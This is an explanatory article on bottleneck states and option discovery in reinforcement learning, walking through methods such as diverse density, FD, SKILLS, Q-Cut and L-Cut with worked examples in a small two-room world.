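# Finding subgoals that recur across tasks: bottleneck states and option discovery in reinforcement learning

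## What are options and bottleneck states, and why would an agent look for them?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent usually makes one small choice at a time, such as a step to the left or the press of a button, so a long task becomes a very long chain of choices. An option is a larger piece of behaviour, such as walking to the door, that the agent can choose as if it were a single action. A bottleneck state is a place that many routes between other places must pass through, such as a doorway. Several families of algorithms use an agent's own experience to find bottleneck states, then build options that lead to them.

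### States, policies and values

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each transition. "Markov" means the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one.

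Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next move, 0.9 on the move after that, and 0.81 on the one after that. The value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. The action-value function gives the same total for each pair of state and first action.

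A world with seven states can show how this works. It has two rooms with a door, D, between them. The left room has three states, L1, L2 and L3, and the agent can step from any of them to any other. The right room has states R1, R2 and R3, connected in the same way. The door connects only to L3 and R1. Every move takes one step and works in both directions. The transition graph of this world has a node for each state and an edge between each pair of states the agent can move between. It has eight edges, three in each room and two at the door.

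Suppose the only reward is 1, for entering R3, which ends the attempt. The quickest route from L1 to R3 goes through L3, D and R1. The reward comes on the fourth move, so under the best policy L1 has a value of 0.9³, or 0.729. L2 has the same value, L3 has 0.81, D has 0.9, and R1 and R2 have 1.

An agent with a model of the moves can compute these numbers by value iteration. It starts with every value at zero and sweeps through the states repeatedly. On each sweep it resets a state's value to the best it can get from one move: the immediate reward plus γ times the current value of the next state. The correct values spread outwards from R3 by one step per sweep. R1 and R2 are correct after the first sweep, D after the second, L3 after the third, and L1 and L2 after the fourth. Many learning methods that have no model, such as the basic form of Q-learning, also adjust their estimates one move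 at a time and are slow for the same reason. This slowness is a serious problem when thousands of states lie between the agent and the reward.

### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest addition to this framework that would let an agent plan and learn in larger steps. They define an option by three parts: an initiation set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, the option stops when the door is open, and the initiation set contains the states in which there is a door to open. Because the initiation set limits where an option can start, a policy for docking a robot with its battery charger need only cover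 the states in which the charger is in sight.

In the seven-state world, a go-to-the-door option could start anywhere in the left room. Its policy moves the agent from L1 or L2 to L3, and from L3 to D, where the option stops. In the simplest scheme, the agent uses a rule called the top-level policy to choose an option, follows that option until it stops, and then chooses again. An ordinary one-step action, called a primitive action, also counts as an option because it always stops after one step, so the agent can choose among short and long behaviours in the same way. To evaluate an option that runs for k steps, the planner adds the discounted rewards along the way to γ^k times the value of the final state.

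When we repeat value iteration with the go-to-the-door option added to the actions, D has its correct value of 0.9 after two sweeps. On the third sweep, the option carries that value from D to L1 in a single update. The option takes two steps, so L1 gets a value of 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729. All the values in the left room are now correct after three sweeps, compared with four using single moves alone. The option saves only one sweep because the rooms are small.

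The benefit of planning with options was larger in the grid of four rooms that Sutton and colleagues used. Each move there went in the intended direction two times in three and otherwise in one of the other directions. They built eight options by hand, two per room, each leading to one of the room's two hallways, and gave the planner accurate models of them. With the goal in a hallway, two sweeps with the hallway options gave every cell an accurate value, while two sweeps with single moves left most cells at their starting value of zero. They pointed out that this case was particularly favourable because the goal was the target of some of the options. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never solve the task. Combining them with single moves still gave a close approximation of the values everywhere by the fourth sweep, when single moves alone would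 have reached only the cells near the goal.

Options don't increase the maximum reward an agent can earn, because in principle it could earn the same reward with the right sequence of single moves. Şimşek (2008), in *Behavioral Building Blocks for Autonomous Agents*, describes the gain as speed.

### How a pseudo-reward trains an option

The hallway options above had hand-written policies, but an agent can also learn an option's policy by trial and error. To learn it, the agent needs a reward, and the task's own reward may be far away or absent. An option therefore usually has its own pseudo-reward, an internal signal separate from the task's reward.

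The go-to-the-door option gives a pseudo-reward of 1 for entering D, and then ends. Counting only this pseudo-reward, L3 has a value of 1, and L1 and L2 each have a value of 0.9. From L1, stepping to L3 earns the pseudo-reward on the second move and scores 0.9, while going through L2 first delays it to the third move and scores 0.81, so the option's policy takes the direct route. The calculation ignores the task's own reward, so the policy is the same whether that reward is at R3, at R2 or nowhere.

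Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in their four-rooms environment. Their agent moved at random, with no goal to reach and every ordinary reward set to zero. For each hallway option, they assigned a subgoal value of 1 to the target hallway and 0 to every other state outside the room. The learned values reliably approached their ideal levels. In their general formulation, an option maximises the ordinary reward collected along the way plus the subgoal value at the end. Many later methods drop the ordinary reward and use only the subgoal value. The two versions agree when there are no ordinary rewards or penalties along the way, and they differ when the shortest path crosses states with penalties.

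The pseudo-reward trains only the option's own policy. The top-level policy still learns from the task's reward, so it can learn not to choose the option if going to the door does not help with the task.

### Why larger steps might help

*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), groups the possible gains for a learning agent mainly under credit assignment, exploration and transfer. Credit assignment means working out which earlier choices led to a later reward. Options help with this in the sweeps above because value jumps from the place where an option stops to every place where it could have started. A bottleneck subgoal also reduces the work, because value need only spread along paths that pass through it.

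Options can help an agent explore because random movement is slow to get from one room to another. An agent that has not yet found any reward has little to guide it, and a purely random walk from L1 takes nine steps on average to reach D, while the option takes two. If the left room had ten states, all linked to one another, the random walk would need 100 steps on average and the option would still need two. Even from the door, the random walk returns to the left room half the time.

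Transfer means reusing what the agent learned on one task in another. A task family is a set of tasks that share one environment and differ in where the agent starts, what the goal is, or what is rewarded. An agent that can reach D from anywhere in the left room has part of the solution for a goal at R1, R2 or R3, but this skill doesn't help it get from L1 to L2. Klissarov and colleagues argue that bottlenecks tend to carry over between tasks because they depend on which moves are possible, and those stay the same when the reward changes.

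However, discovering options can take more experience and computation than solving a single task directly with primitive actions, so it is worthwhile only if the agent uses the options often enough afterwards. A poor set of options can also prevent the agent from finding the best solution if it cannot use primitive actions as well. Şimşek considers this often acceptable, because an agent using only primitive actions may not find any solution in a reasonable time.

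### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of solving problems in larger steps is older than options. In 1968, Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* analyzed the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank or in the boat. A literal description uses elementary moves such as loading one person, crossing, and unloading one person, so taking two people across requires five moves. Amarel noticed that the rules concern only the group sizes once loading or unloading is complete, so he combined the elementary moves into macro-actions that skip the states in between. This was part of a series of five reformulations, each of which made the puzzle easier to solve. He also expected large gains from discovering regularities in the space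 of possible situations, which is close to what bottleneck methods were later designed to do automatically.

Two decades later Iba (1989), in *A Heuristic Approach to the Discovery of Macro-operators*, automated part of this. A macro-operator is a sequence of moves that a problem solver treats as one. Iba's program, MACLEARN, solved peg solitaire and sliding-tile puzzles by search, using a score that estimated how promising each position was. The score often has to fall before it can rise again on the way to a solution. Whenever the search reached a peak in the score, the program took the moves since the previous peak, generalised them, and proposed the result as a macro. Later searches could then use the macro to cross the dip in one step.

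In one small solitaire puzzle that always takes six jumps, a two-jump macro used twice cut the solution to four steps. But each new macro gives the search one more thing to try at every position, so Iba added filters. One rejected macros that duplicated existing ones or grew too long. Another, which Iba ran by hand after a batch of training puzzles, deleted any macro that had never appeared in a solution. After practice on easier puzzles, the program solved harder ones that it could not solve directly. Keeping the macros that prove useful across several problems is a rough form of searching for subgoals that recur across tasks.

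A macro of this kind is a fixed sequence of moves, whereas an option has a policy and can respond to what happens while it runs. If a gust of wind or a slippery floor sends the agent to the wrong square, the option's policy gives the next action from there.

### The discovery problem

Sutton and colleagues took the subgoals as given and said so: their paper leaves open where subgoals come from. Option discovery is the problem of filling that gap. The agent must construct a set of options from experience, which means settling a start set, a policy and a stopping rule for each one. Klissarov and colleagues describe most approaches as versions of a single loop:

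1. The agent acts in the environment, using the options and top-level policy it has so far, and stores what happens.
2. From this data it specifies objectives, that is, what each option should achieve. A subgoal with its pseudo-reward is the common form.
3. It learns the options, training each policy on its objective and setting the rules for starting and stopping.
4. It improves the top-level policy, so that it chooses better among the options now available. Then the loop begins again.

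For a robot that handles objects, the specification step might choose grasping as a subgoal and define a pseudo-reward that the robot receives when its hand holds the object. The learning step would train the grasp to start when an object is near and stop when the hand has closed on it. In the last step, the robot would learn when grasping is worthwhile.

In a bottleneck method, the specification step searches the data for bottleneck states and attaches a pseudo-reward of 1 to each. The methods differ mainly in how they search, since the rest of the loop varies little. Many search only once, after an initial period of data collection, so the agent may never build options for a region it discovers later.

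### Three descriptions of a bottleneck

Researchers would agree that the doorway is a bottleneck, but they have defined bottlenecks in three ways. In one, a bottleneck is a state that is common on successful attempts at a task and rare on failed ones. The diverse density score is based on this idea. If the agent starts in the left room and must reach R3 within a time limit, every successful attempt passes through D, and many failed ones never leave the left room.

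Bottlenecks can also be described by the structure of the transition graph, without considering whether the agent succeeds. Under this description, a bottleneck lies on the border between regions that are densely connected inside but only loosely connected to each other, so removing a few edges separates them. In the seven-state world, removing the single edge between L3 and D cuts off the left room.

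The remaining description also uses the map, but defines a bottleneck as a state that lies on many of the shortest paths between other states. Betweenness measures this. Şimşek proposed it as a general account of which skills are useful, one that would apply across tasks and environments without reference to their details.

These descriptions overlap a good deal but are not equivalent. The one based on successes and failures depends on the goal, so changing the goal can change which states it identifies as bottlenecks. The two based on the map need only the possible moves. The descriptions can give different results even in the toy world, because a trip from L1 to R3 must pass through L3 and R1 as well as D, and a method needs some criterion for choosing the door over its neighbours.

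Whichever description an algorithm uses, the subgoals it finds raise two further questions. The first is whether they help with almost any goal or only with tasks that happen to cross the bottleneck. Writers on AI use the term convergent instrumental means for things that help with a wide range of final goals, such as staying operational or holding resources. A doorway that serves many tasks seems similar on a smaller scale, but it does nothing for an agent whose goal lies in the room where it started. The second question is whether the agent comes to value the door for itself or only as a way to reach other places, since the pseudo-reward used to train the go-to-the-door option counts arrival at D as a success whatever lies beyond it.

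## How can subgoals be found by comparing successful and failed attempts?

An agent that tries a task many times can record the states it passes through and which attempts reach the goal. *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (McGovern and Barto, 2001) uses this record to find doorways. Their companion paper of the same year, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*, describes the same method and adds a test on a simulated robot.

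Methods that compare successful and failed attempts look for bottlenecks, which are common in the successful attempts and rare in the failed ones. A bottleneck can be something other than a place. In a game where the agent must find a key before it can open a door, holding the key is a bottleneck because every successful attempt includes it.

### Why counting visits is not enough

Counting every visit to each state and picking the highest count fails to find a doorway. An agent that hasn't yet learned the task wanders inside a room and then crosses the doorway in a step or two, so the cells inside the room collect most of the visits. In the seven-state world, the agent takes an average of nine steps to get from L1 to D, so it visits the three left-room states an average of three times each before it first reaches D.

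Counting each state at most once per attempt makes a doorway between rooms easier to identify. The agent must cross the doorway to get from one room to the other, so every successful attempt adds one to the doorway's count, while many successful attempts miss any particular cell inside a large room. McGovern and Barto compared these first-visit counts with counts of every visit in a 21-by-10 grid with two rooms, using attempts from the middle of learning in 30 separate runs. The doorway cells were much easier to see in the first-visit counts.

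They still didn't want to rely on first-visit counts, which were noisy and provided no principled way to use the failed attempts. It also wasn't clear how to count visits when the states are continuous or very numerous.

### Diverse density

McGovern and Barto treated the search as a multiple-instance learning problem. Labels in this kind of problem apply to bags of examples rather than to individual examples. A positive bag contains at least one example of the thing to be learned and a negative bag contains none, but the learner doesn't know which example in a positive bag matters. Suppose some employees can open a storeroom and others can't, and each has a ring of keys. The storeroom key is on the ring of every employee who can open it and on no one else's.

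In reinforcement learning, each attempt is a bag and the states visited during it are the examples. Successful attempts are positive bags and failed ones are negative bags. The subgoal corresponds to the storeroom key.

To score the candidates, McGovern and Barto used diverse density, a measure that Maron and Lozano-Pérez had devised for this kind of problem. The diverse density of a candidate state t is the probability that t is the right answer, given all the bags. If every candidate is equally likely at the start, the best candidate is the one with the highest product of one factor per bag:

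DD(t) = ∏ Pr(t | Bᵢ⁺) × ∏ Pr(t | Bᵢ⁻)

The first product runs over the successful attempts and the second over the failed ones. Each factor depends on how well the states along that attempt match t. Write p₁ for the probability that the first state on the attempt matches t, p₂ for the second, and so on up to pₖ. The factors are then:

- for a success, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)
- for a failure, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

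The success factor is the probability that at least one state on the path matches the candidate, and the failure factor is the probability that none does. This is a noisy-or model, in which a single match is enough but each match is uncertain.

The probability of a match is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) function of the distance between the two states, so a state near the candidate counts as a partial match. Suppose the function gives 1 for an exact match and 0.37 for a cell one step away. A successful path that passes through two cells next to the candidate, and no others nearby, then contributes 1 − (1 − 0.37)², or about 0.6.

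The word "diverse" fits because the factors are multiplied. Many visits on one successful path can't give a state a high score, because that path supplies only one factor, which can't exceed 1. The state needs to lie on or near many different successful paths.

### The score in the seven-state world

Suppose the agent has made five attempts in the seven-state world. Four succeeded, with the start at L1 or L2 and the goal at R2 or R3:

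- L1, L3, D, R1, R2
- L2, L3, D, R1, R2
- L1, L3, D, R1, R3
- L2, L3, D, R1, R3

In the failed attempt, the agent wandered among L1, L2 and L3 until time ran out.

With only seven states, we can replace the Gaussian with two numbers. A success contributes a factor of 0.9 if it contains the candidate and 0.1 if it doesn't, and for a failure these values are swapped. D lies on all four successes and not on the failure, so it scores 0.9⁴ × 0.9 = 0.590. The last column of the table shows the scores after a second failure, along the path L1, L3, D.

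| State | Successes containing it | On the failed attempt? | Score | Score after a second failure (L1, L3, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 of 4 | yes | 0.0008 | 0.00008 |
| L2 | 2 of 4 | yes | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |
| L3 | 4 of 4 | yes | 0.066 | 0.0066 |
| D | 4 of 4 | no | 0.590 | 0.059 |
| R1 | 4 of 4 | no | 0.590 | 0.531 |
| R2 | 2 of 4 | no | 0.0073 | 0.0066 |
| R3 | 2 of 4 | no | 0.0073 | 0.0066 |

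R2 and R3 score badly only because the goal varied. If the goal had been R3 every time, R3 would have been on all four successful paths and scored 0.590, the same as the door. Varying the start has the same effect on L1 and L2. L3 and D score differently only because of the failed attempt. Without it, L3, D and R1 would all have scored 0.656.

D and R1 tie on the first five attempts, because every path through the door to either goal also passes through R1. In the second failure, the agent reached the door and then ran out of time. That is no evidence against the door as a subgoal, but D's score falls by a factor of ten, so R1 wrongly scores far higher.

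### From a score to an option

McGovern and Barto's agent searches for subgoals while it is still learning the task. After each attempt it adds a new bag to its collection, recomputes the diverse density and notes which states are at a peak. Early on there are few bags and the peaks jump around, so the agent keeps a running average c for each state, starting at zero. Each time a state turns up as a peak, the agent updates it:

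c ← λ(c + 1)

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If a state is a peak every time, its average c rises towards the solution of c = λ(c + 1), which is λ/(1 − λ). When λ is 0.9, this limit is 9. The average then starts 0.9, 1.71, 2.44 and passes half the limit on the seventh update. When a state's average rises above a threshold, the agent considers building an option for it. McGovern and Barto wanted the threshold to pick out peaks that appear early and persist. But their pseudocode updates the average only for peaks, so a state's average doesn't fall on attempts when it isn't a peak, and seven scattered appearances would raise it as much as seven in a row.

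The candidate must also pass a static filter, which rules out states near the start and the goal. When the start and goal don't move, those states lie on nearly every successful path, so they would otherwise be chosen as subgoals. The idea comes from Iba's filters on macros. The designer sets the filter separately for each task. In the seven-state world, a filter that removes every state within one step of a start or a goal would leave only D, so it would find the door without using the score.

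Once a state passes, the agent builds the option from its saved attempts. It finds each occurrence of the subgoal and adds the states from the n steps before it to the option's initiation set. The successful paths above add L1, L2 and L3 when n = 2, but only L3 when n = 1. The option stops when the agent reaches the subgoal or leaves the initiation set.

The agent receives a pseudo-reward of −1 for each step and 0 when the option ends, so the best policy ends the option as quickly as possible. Leaving the initiation set also ends the option, and the agent can receive an extra penalty for this because it might otherwise be the quickest ending. The agent learns the policy by experience replay, rerunning the learning updates on stored transitions instead of collecting new ones, so it can use the option as soon as it creates it.

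### The two-room experiments

McGovern and Barto tested the method in the two-room grid. Each attempt began at a random cell in the left room, and the goal was in the lower right corner. Each move went in the chosen direction 90% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The agent could create one option per run, and they averaged the results over 30 runs.

This test did not use failures. An attempt counted as a success if the agent reached the goal, no matter how long it took, and the agent created no negative bags. With only positive bags, diverse density is a smoothed version of the first-visit count. The experiment therefore supports looking for what successful paths have in common, but it provides little evidence about whether comparing them with failures helps.

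After 25 attempts, the average diverse density peaked near the doorway, and the agents chose cells there as subgoals more often than any others. Options became available at about the twentieth attempt. From then on, the agent with options reached the goal in considerably fewer steps than an agent with only single moves, and the gap between their learning curves was larger than one standard deviation.

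The agent with an option had also done extra computation by replaying its experience to train the option. McGovern and Barto therefore ran two controls that created no options. One agent did roughly the same amount of replay over the whole grid, and learned faster than the agent with only single moves but slower than the agent with the option. The other agent replayed only experience from states in the option's initiation set, used it to update the main value function, and did almost exactly as well as the agent with the option.

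Within a single task, then, most of the gain came from learning a good route to the doorway early, and the agent didn't need an option to store that route. McGovern and Barto similarly concluded that the option's initial policy was a primary reason the option helped.

The option's advantage was clearer when the task changed. The new task moved the goal to the upper right-hand corner and made moves less reliable, so that they succeeded 80% of the time. Each agent started with the option from the corresponding run of the old task, and learned considerably faster than an agent with only single moves. The same was true in many other transfer tasks in this grid.

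They ran controls here too. One agent started with all the old values for single moves, and another started with the old values for the states in the option's initiation set but without the option. Both did far worse than the agent with the option, and worse than an agent that learned from scratch.

The seven-state world suggests why copied values can do harm. Suppose an agent has learned to reach R3 and the goal then moves to R2. If the agent keeps all its values, it goes through the door to R1 and then to R3, where there is no longer any reward, and it has to unlearn the old estimates gradually. If it copies only the values on the near side of the door, those values start high while everything beyond the door starts at zero. Turning back then has a higher estimated value than going on, so the agent can move back and forth around the doorway until the old values fall. The option avoids these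 problems because it stores a route to the door and no estimate of what lies beyond it.

McGovern and Barto also tested the method outside the grid, on a simulated Pioneer robot with seven sonars, a one-dimensional camera and a gripper. The robot had to pick up a ball and put it down close to a wall without touching the wall. McGovern and Barto restricted the possible subgoals to two sensor readings, the width of the ball's image and its distance from the centre of view. Over 30 runs, the subgoals clustered where the ball looked large and was straight ahead, so the robot was close to the ball and facing it. This is a sensible subgoal for any task that involves moving the ball. The test shows that the method can locate a subgoal in a continuous space when its designers have already narrowed the search to readings that describe the ball. The paper reports no learning curves for the robot, so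 the test doesn't show that the subgoal speeds up learning.

### When failures mislead

Two years later, Kretchmar, Feil and Bansal tested diverse density on a larger two-room grid in *Improved Automatic Discovery of Subgoals for Options in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Slight changes to the number of attempts, their length or when recording started made the algorithm fail. Even with good settings it worked only sporadically, usually because a failed attempt had included the doorway.

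The original formula penalizes failures more heavily than the worked example does. If the Gaussian gives 1 for an exact match, a single failed attempt that contains the candidate contributes a factor of 1 − 1 = 0, which makes the whole product zero and rules the state out permanently. This becomes more likely as failed attempts accumulate. If one failed attempt in ten crosses the doorway, the chance that 20 failures all miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. McGovern and Barto anticipated the problem and suggested adjusting the width of the Gaussian so that each state on a failed attempt counts for less, or giving each attempt a degree of success.

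Kretchmar and colleagues also objected to measuring distance in space. Two cells on either side of a wall are close together on the map but may be many steps apart for the agent, and some tasks have no physical distances. They criticized the static filter too, because it requires the designer to know something about the task in advance. Before filtering, the states around the goal scored highest in the two-room task, followed by those around the start and then the doorway.

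Their alternative, the FD algorithm, uses only the successful paths. It removes any loops and gives each state a frequency score, the share of paths that contain it. It then multiplies this by a distance score, which is highest for states halfway along a path and lowest at the two ends. Distance is measured in steps along the path, divided by the path's length, so the algorithm needs no map. Unlike the static filter, FD doesn't exclude states near the goal, but they need a much higher frequency to be chosen.

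The four successes in the seven-state world each take four steps. D is two steps from either end, so it gets the maximum distance score of 1 in the simplest version of the formula. L3 and R1 are one step from an end and get 0.5. All three lie on every successful path, so D scores highest, whereas diverse density tied it with R1. FD passes the distance score through a Gaussian curve before multiplying, but the order stays the same.

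FD depends on the door being halfway along the path, as it is in this example. A door two steps from the start of a twenty-step path would get a distance score of only 0.2. The algorithm also keeps each state's smallest distance over all the paths, so a single attempt that begins right beside the door lowers the door's score.

Kretchmar and colleagues tested FD on two rooms joined by a doorway two cells long, and one of the two doorway cells scored highest. They ignored roughly the first 150 attempts, because early paths are long and inefficient, and used the next 50. By then the agent had learned to reach the goal fairly directly, whereas McGovern and Barto's agents were using their options from about the twentieth attempt. Kretchmar and colleagues did not test whether the resulting option speeds up learning on this task or any other.

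### Comparing solutions to many tasks

The methods described so far compare many attempts at one task. Several researchers instead compared solutions to different tasks, though they didn't all compare the same thing. Comparing across tasks comes closer to finding what the tasks share.

The earliest of these methods doesn't look for subgoals at all. In 1995, Thrun and Schwartz, in *Finding Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an algorithm called SKILLS that looks for pieces of policy that several tasks can share. A skill is a policy that covers only some of the states, and each task has a set of weights for how much it uses each skill. The algorithm tries to minimise

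E = performance loss + η × description length

The performance loss is the value lost by using shared skills instead of each task's own best actions, summed over all states and tasks. The description length is roughly the number of entries needed to write down every policy, with a shared skill written only once. The constant η sets the weight of each entry relative to the performance loss.

In the seven-state world, if one task has its goal at R2 and another has its goal at R3, the best actions for the two tasks are identical in L1, L2, L3 and D. Storing these actions separately for each task takes eight entries, while a shared skill takes four with no loss of performance. The best actions differ at R1. Moving to R2 in both tasks would save one more entry, but the agent heading for R3 would take an extra move. Its value at R1 would fall from 1 to 0.9, and its value in every state behind R1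 would fall too. If η is small, the skill ends before R1.

The boundary of the skill therefore falls around the door, even though the algorithm never counts visits or scores states as subgoals. Thrun and Schwartz found the same thing in a grid with three rooms in a row and four tasks, each running from one corner to the opposite corner. When they allowed two skills, one led to the left door and the other to the right door, and each served two tasks. With six skills, two carried the agent across the middle room and four moved it out of the corners.

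The algorithm took up to ten times as long to find useful skills as to find nearly optimal policies, because it needs fairly accurate values before it can identify which actions the tasks have in common. In a larger maze with 20 tasks and 25 skills, training was typically another order of magnitude slower and the skills were less stable. Thrun and Schwartz conjectured that the skills would help with new tasks but did not test this.

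Pickett and Barto (2002) also looked for agreement between policies, but they started from finished solutions. Their algorithm, *PolicyBlocks*, builds macro-actions from what the solutions to earlier tasks have in common, and they report that these speed up learning on later, related tasks.

Comparing policies can give different results from comparing visited states. In the worked example, every successful path passes through R1, so R1 scores high on visits. But the policies for the two tasks take different actions there, so the shared policy ends at R1. The difference is larger when tasks cross a door in opposite directions. Both tasks add to the door's visit count, but their policies take different actions there.

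Other researchers did count visits across tasks. Digney introduced Nested Q-learning in *Emergent Hierarchical Control Structures* (1996). The method replaces one large value function with many smaller ones that the agent can recombine without losing what it has learned. In *Learning Hierarchical Control Structure for Multiple Tasks and Changing Environments* (1998), he improved the method and tested it on a simulated robot that performed a series of related tasks. McGovern and Barto report that his system picks subgoals where the agent visits often or where the reward gradient is high, meaning that the reward changes sharply from one state to the next. This doesn't require anyone to label attempts as successes or failures, but an agent can also visit a state often because it gets stuck there.

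A simpler approach, from 2002, assumes that the agent will face many different goals in an environment that otherwise stays the same. It counts state visits and greedily picks subgoals from the counts. It found the bottlenecks in a grid that had them, and even in an empty grid it produced options that let the agent explore more quickly.

In a corridor of seven cells with no doorway, the middle cell still gets the highest count because it is on the way to more places. Of the 21 trips between pairs of cells, 15 start at, end at or pass through the middle cell, while only six involve a given end cell. With enough tasks, the count comes close to betweenness, which counts the same trips directly on the map. An agent can therefore benefit from subgoals that are not bottlenecks in the usual sense.

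### What a record of attempts misses

An agent that has never reached its goal has no successes to compare with its failures. McGovern and Barto acknowledge that their agent must first reach the goal using single moves or options that a designer has supplied. Their method therefore can't discover an option to reach the door on tasks where the agent needs that option to find the goal, which are the tasks where it would help most. This is less of a problem for transfer, because an agent could learn the option on an easy task, such as one with its goal just beyond the door, and then use it on a harder task in the same rooms.

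The comparison also requires a definition of success. In a task with one goal and no time limit, the agent eventually reaches the goal, so there are no failures. A time limit creates failures, but in many of them the agent will have gone through the door before running out of time. McGovern and Barto say that defining success can be tricky in more complicated environments.

The course slides *Automatically Learning Useful Subgoals/Options* raise the case of several valid paths to the goal. Suppose the seven-state world had a second door from L3 to R1, and two of the four successful attempts used one door and two used the other. Each door would then score 0.0073, no better than the goal states, even though the agent has to use one of them. L3 and R1 would keep their scores. This may be acceptable, since the agent depends less on either door when it has two, but a method meant to find doorways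 would report none.

A door that leads away from the goal scores even lower. If the seven-state world had a third room with its own door from L1, no successful path to R2 or R3 would use that door. It would score at most 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.00009, which is 6,561 times lower than D's score before the second failure. If the next task then put the goal in the third room, the agent would have an option that took it to the wrong door. It may have gone through the right door many times during failed attempts, but each of those visits would have lowered that door's score.

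## How can bottlenecks be found from the map of the environment alone?

An agent can learn which moves are possible without ever reaching its goal. It records the transitions it experiences as edges in a transition graph, and a doorway has the same position in that graph whether or not a goal is defined. Some methods divide the graph into regions and treat the states where the regions meet as bottlenecks. Others count how many paths pass through each state.

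### Cutting the map between a source and a target

*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) treats the graph as a network of pipes, where each edge has a capacity, the most that can flow along it. The agent picks a source state and a target state and looks for the minimum cut, the set of edges with the smallest total capacity whose removal leaves no route from source to target. A doorway limits the flow between two rooms, so the minimum cut between states in different rooms usually falls there.

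The choice of capacities affects where the cut falls. If an edge's capacity is the number of times the agent has used it, early wandering around the start inflates the capacities there, making bottlenecks harder to find. Giving every edge the same capacity ignores how the agent moves. Menache and colleagues got the best results from a compromise that sets the capacity of the edge from i to j to the fraction of visits to i after which the agent moved to j.

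Suppose an agent has wandered at random through the seven-state world for a long time, and we take L1 as the source and R3 as the target. From L3 the agent can move to L1, L2 or D, so the edge from L3 to D has a capacity of 1/3. D has only two neighbours, so the edge from D to R1 has a capacity of 1/2. Every other cut separating L1 from R3 has a total capacity above 1/3, so the minimum cut is the edge from L3 to D. The agent takes D, the state on the target side of the cut, as its subgoal. If all the edges had the same capacity, the edges on either side of D would tie and the subgoal could be R1 instead.

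The agent keeps a cut only if it separates two regions of reasonable size and crosses only a few edges. It scores each cut by multiplying the number of states on the source side by the number on the target side, then dividing by the number of edges between them. The cut at L3–D scores 3 × 4 / 1 = 12, while cutting off L1 alone scores 1 × 6 / 2 = 3. If the score is above a threshold set by the designer, the agent trains an option by replaying its recorded moves with an artificial reward at the bottleneck.

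Menache and colleagues tested this on McGovern and Barto's two-room task, making a cut every 1,000 steps and averaging over 50 runs. The agent noticeably outperformed ordinary Q-learning within two or three attempts, while McGovern and Barto's method took about 25. They also tried a maze with two passages between the rooms, where the minimum cut includes both passages even if the agent has mostly used one, whereas diverse density can miss both.

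Q-Cut needs a target, though it doesn't need attempts labeled as successes or failures. In these tests the target was the goal, so the agent had to reach the goal before the map included it. A designer can choose another target, such as a state far from the source, but this choice depends on the task.

A single cut of the whole map also becomes less useful as the map grows, so Menache and colleagues proposed a segmented version, which splits the map at each bottleneck it finds and then searches the pieces separately. Two years later, in *Dynamic Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning via Clustering*, Mannor, Menache and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide the map into regions and trained options for travelling to them.

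### Cutting small pieces of the map

A useful state doesn't always separate the whole map into two parts. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, give the example of an open grid with one extra edge joining two distant cells. The two ends of this shortcut are useful to reach, but removing the shortcut leaves the grid connected. The best cut of the whole graph runs through the open grid, and 20 other states lie along it besides the two ends of the shortcut.

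Their algorithm, L-Cut, builds a graph from only the agent's most recent moves, 500 in their tests. If the agent wanders near one end of the shortcut, takes it, and then wanders near the other end, this small graph has two patches joined by a single edge. Cutting the graph in two can then isolate the shortcut.

L-Cut looks for the cut between two blocks of states, A and B, that minimises the normalised cut:

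NCut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(B, A) / vol(B)

Here cut(A, B) is the number of recorded moves from A to B, and vol(A) is the number of recorded moves that start in A. The first term estimates the probability that an agent in A crosses to B on its next move, and the second estimates the reverse. If the agent has made every possible move in the seven-state world equally often, separating the left room from the other four states gives 1/7 + 1/9, or about 0.25. Separating L1 alone gives 2/2 + 2/14, or about 1.14. L-Cut accepted only cuts with a value below 0.05, so the rooms in this example are too small for the cut between them to qualify. A cut between two equal rooms joined by one edge would qualify if each room had more than 40 possible moves.

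Finding the exact minimum is intractable on large graphs, so L-Cut approximates it using an eigenvector of a matrix built from the graph. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of recent moves and doesn't depend on the size of the environment, while Q-Cut's grows with the cube of the number of states the agent has ever visited.

Short samples of experience are noisy, and even an open grid can produce a small graph that seems to have a doorway. L-Cut therefore combines the evidence from many small graphs. Each time a state appears in one, L-Cut records a hit if the state lies on the edge of a good cut. Suppose a real bottleneck state gets a hit with probability p and an ordinary state with a smaller probability q. If the observations are independent, the best rule is to accept a state with h hits in n graphs when

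h/n > ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] / K + ln(C) / (nK), where K = ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

C is how many times worse a false alarm is than a miss, multiplied by the number of ordinary states per bottleneck state. Şimşek later ran L-Cut in a 623-state grid of rooms, estimating p = 0.165 and q = 0.0065 and setting both parts of C to 100. These values give a threshold of about 0.051 + 2.70/n, so a state needs 4 hits after 10 graphs but only 8 after 100. An agent in a new environment doesn't know p or q, so the 2005 version used a simpler rule, accepting a state that had appeared in more than 10 graphs and had hits in more than a quarter of them.

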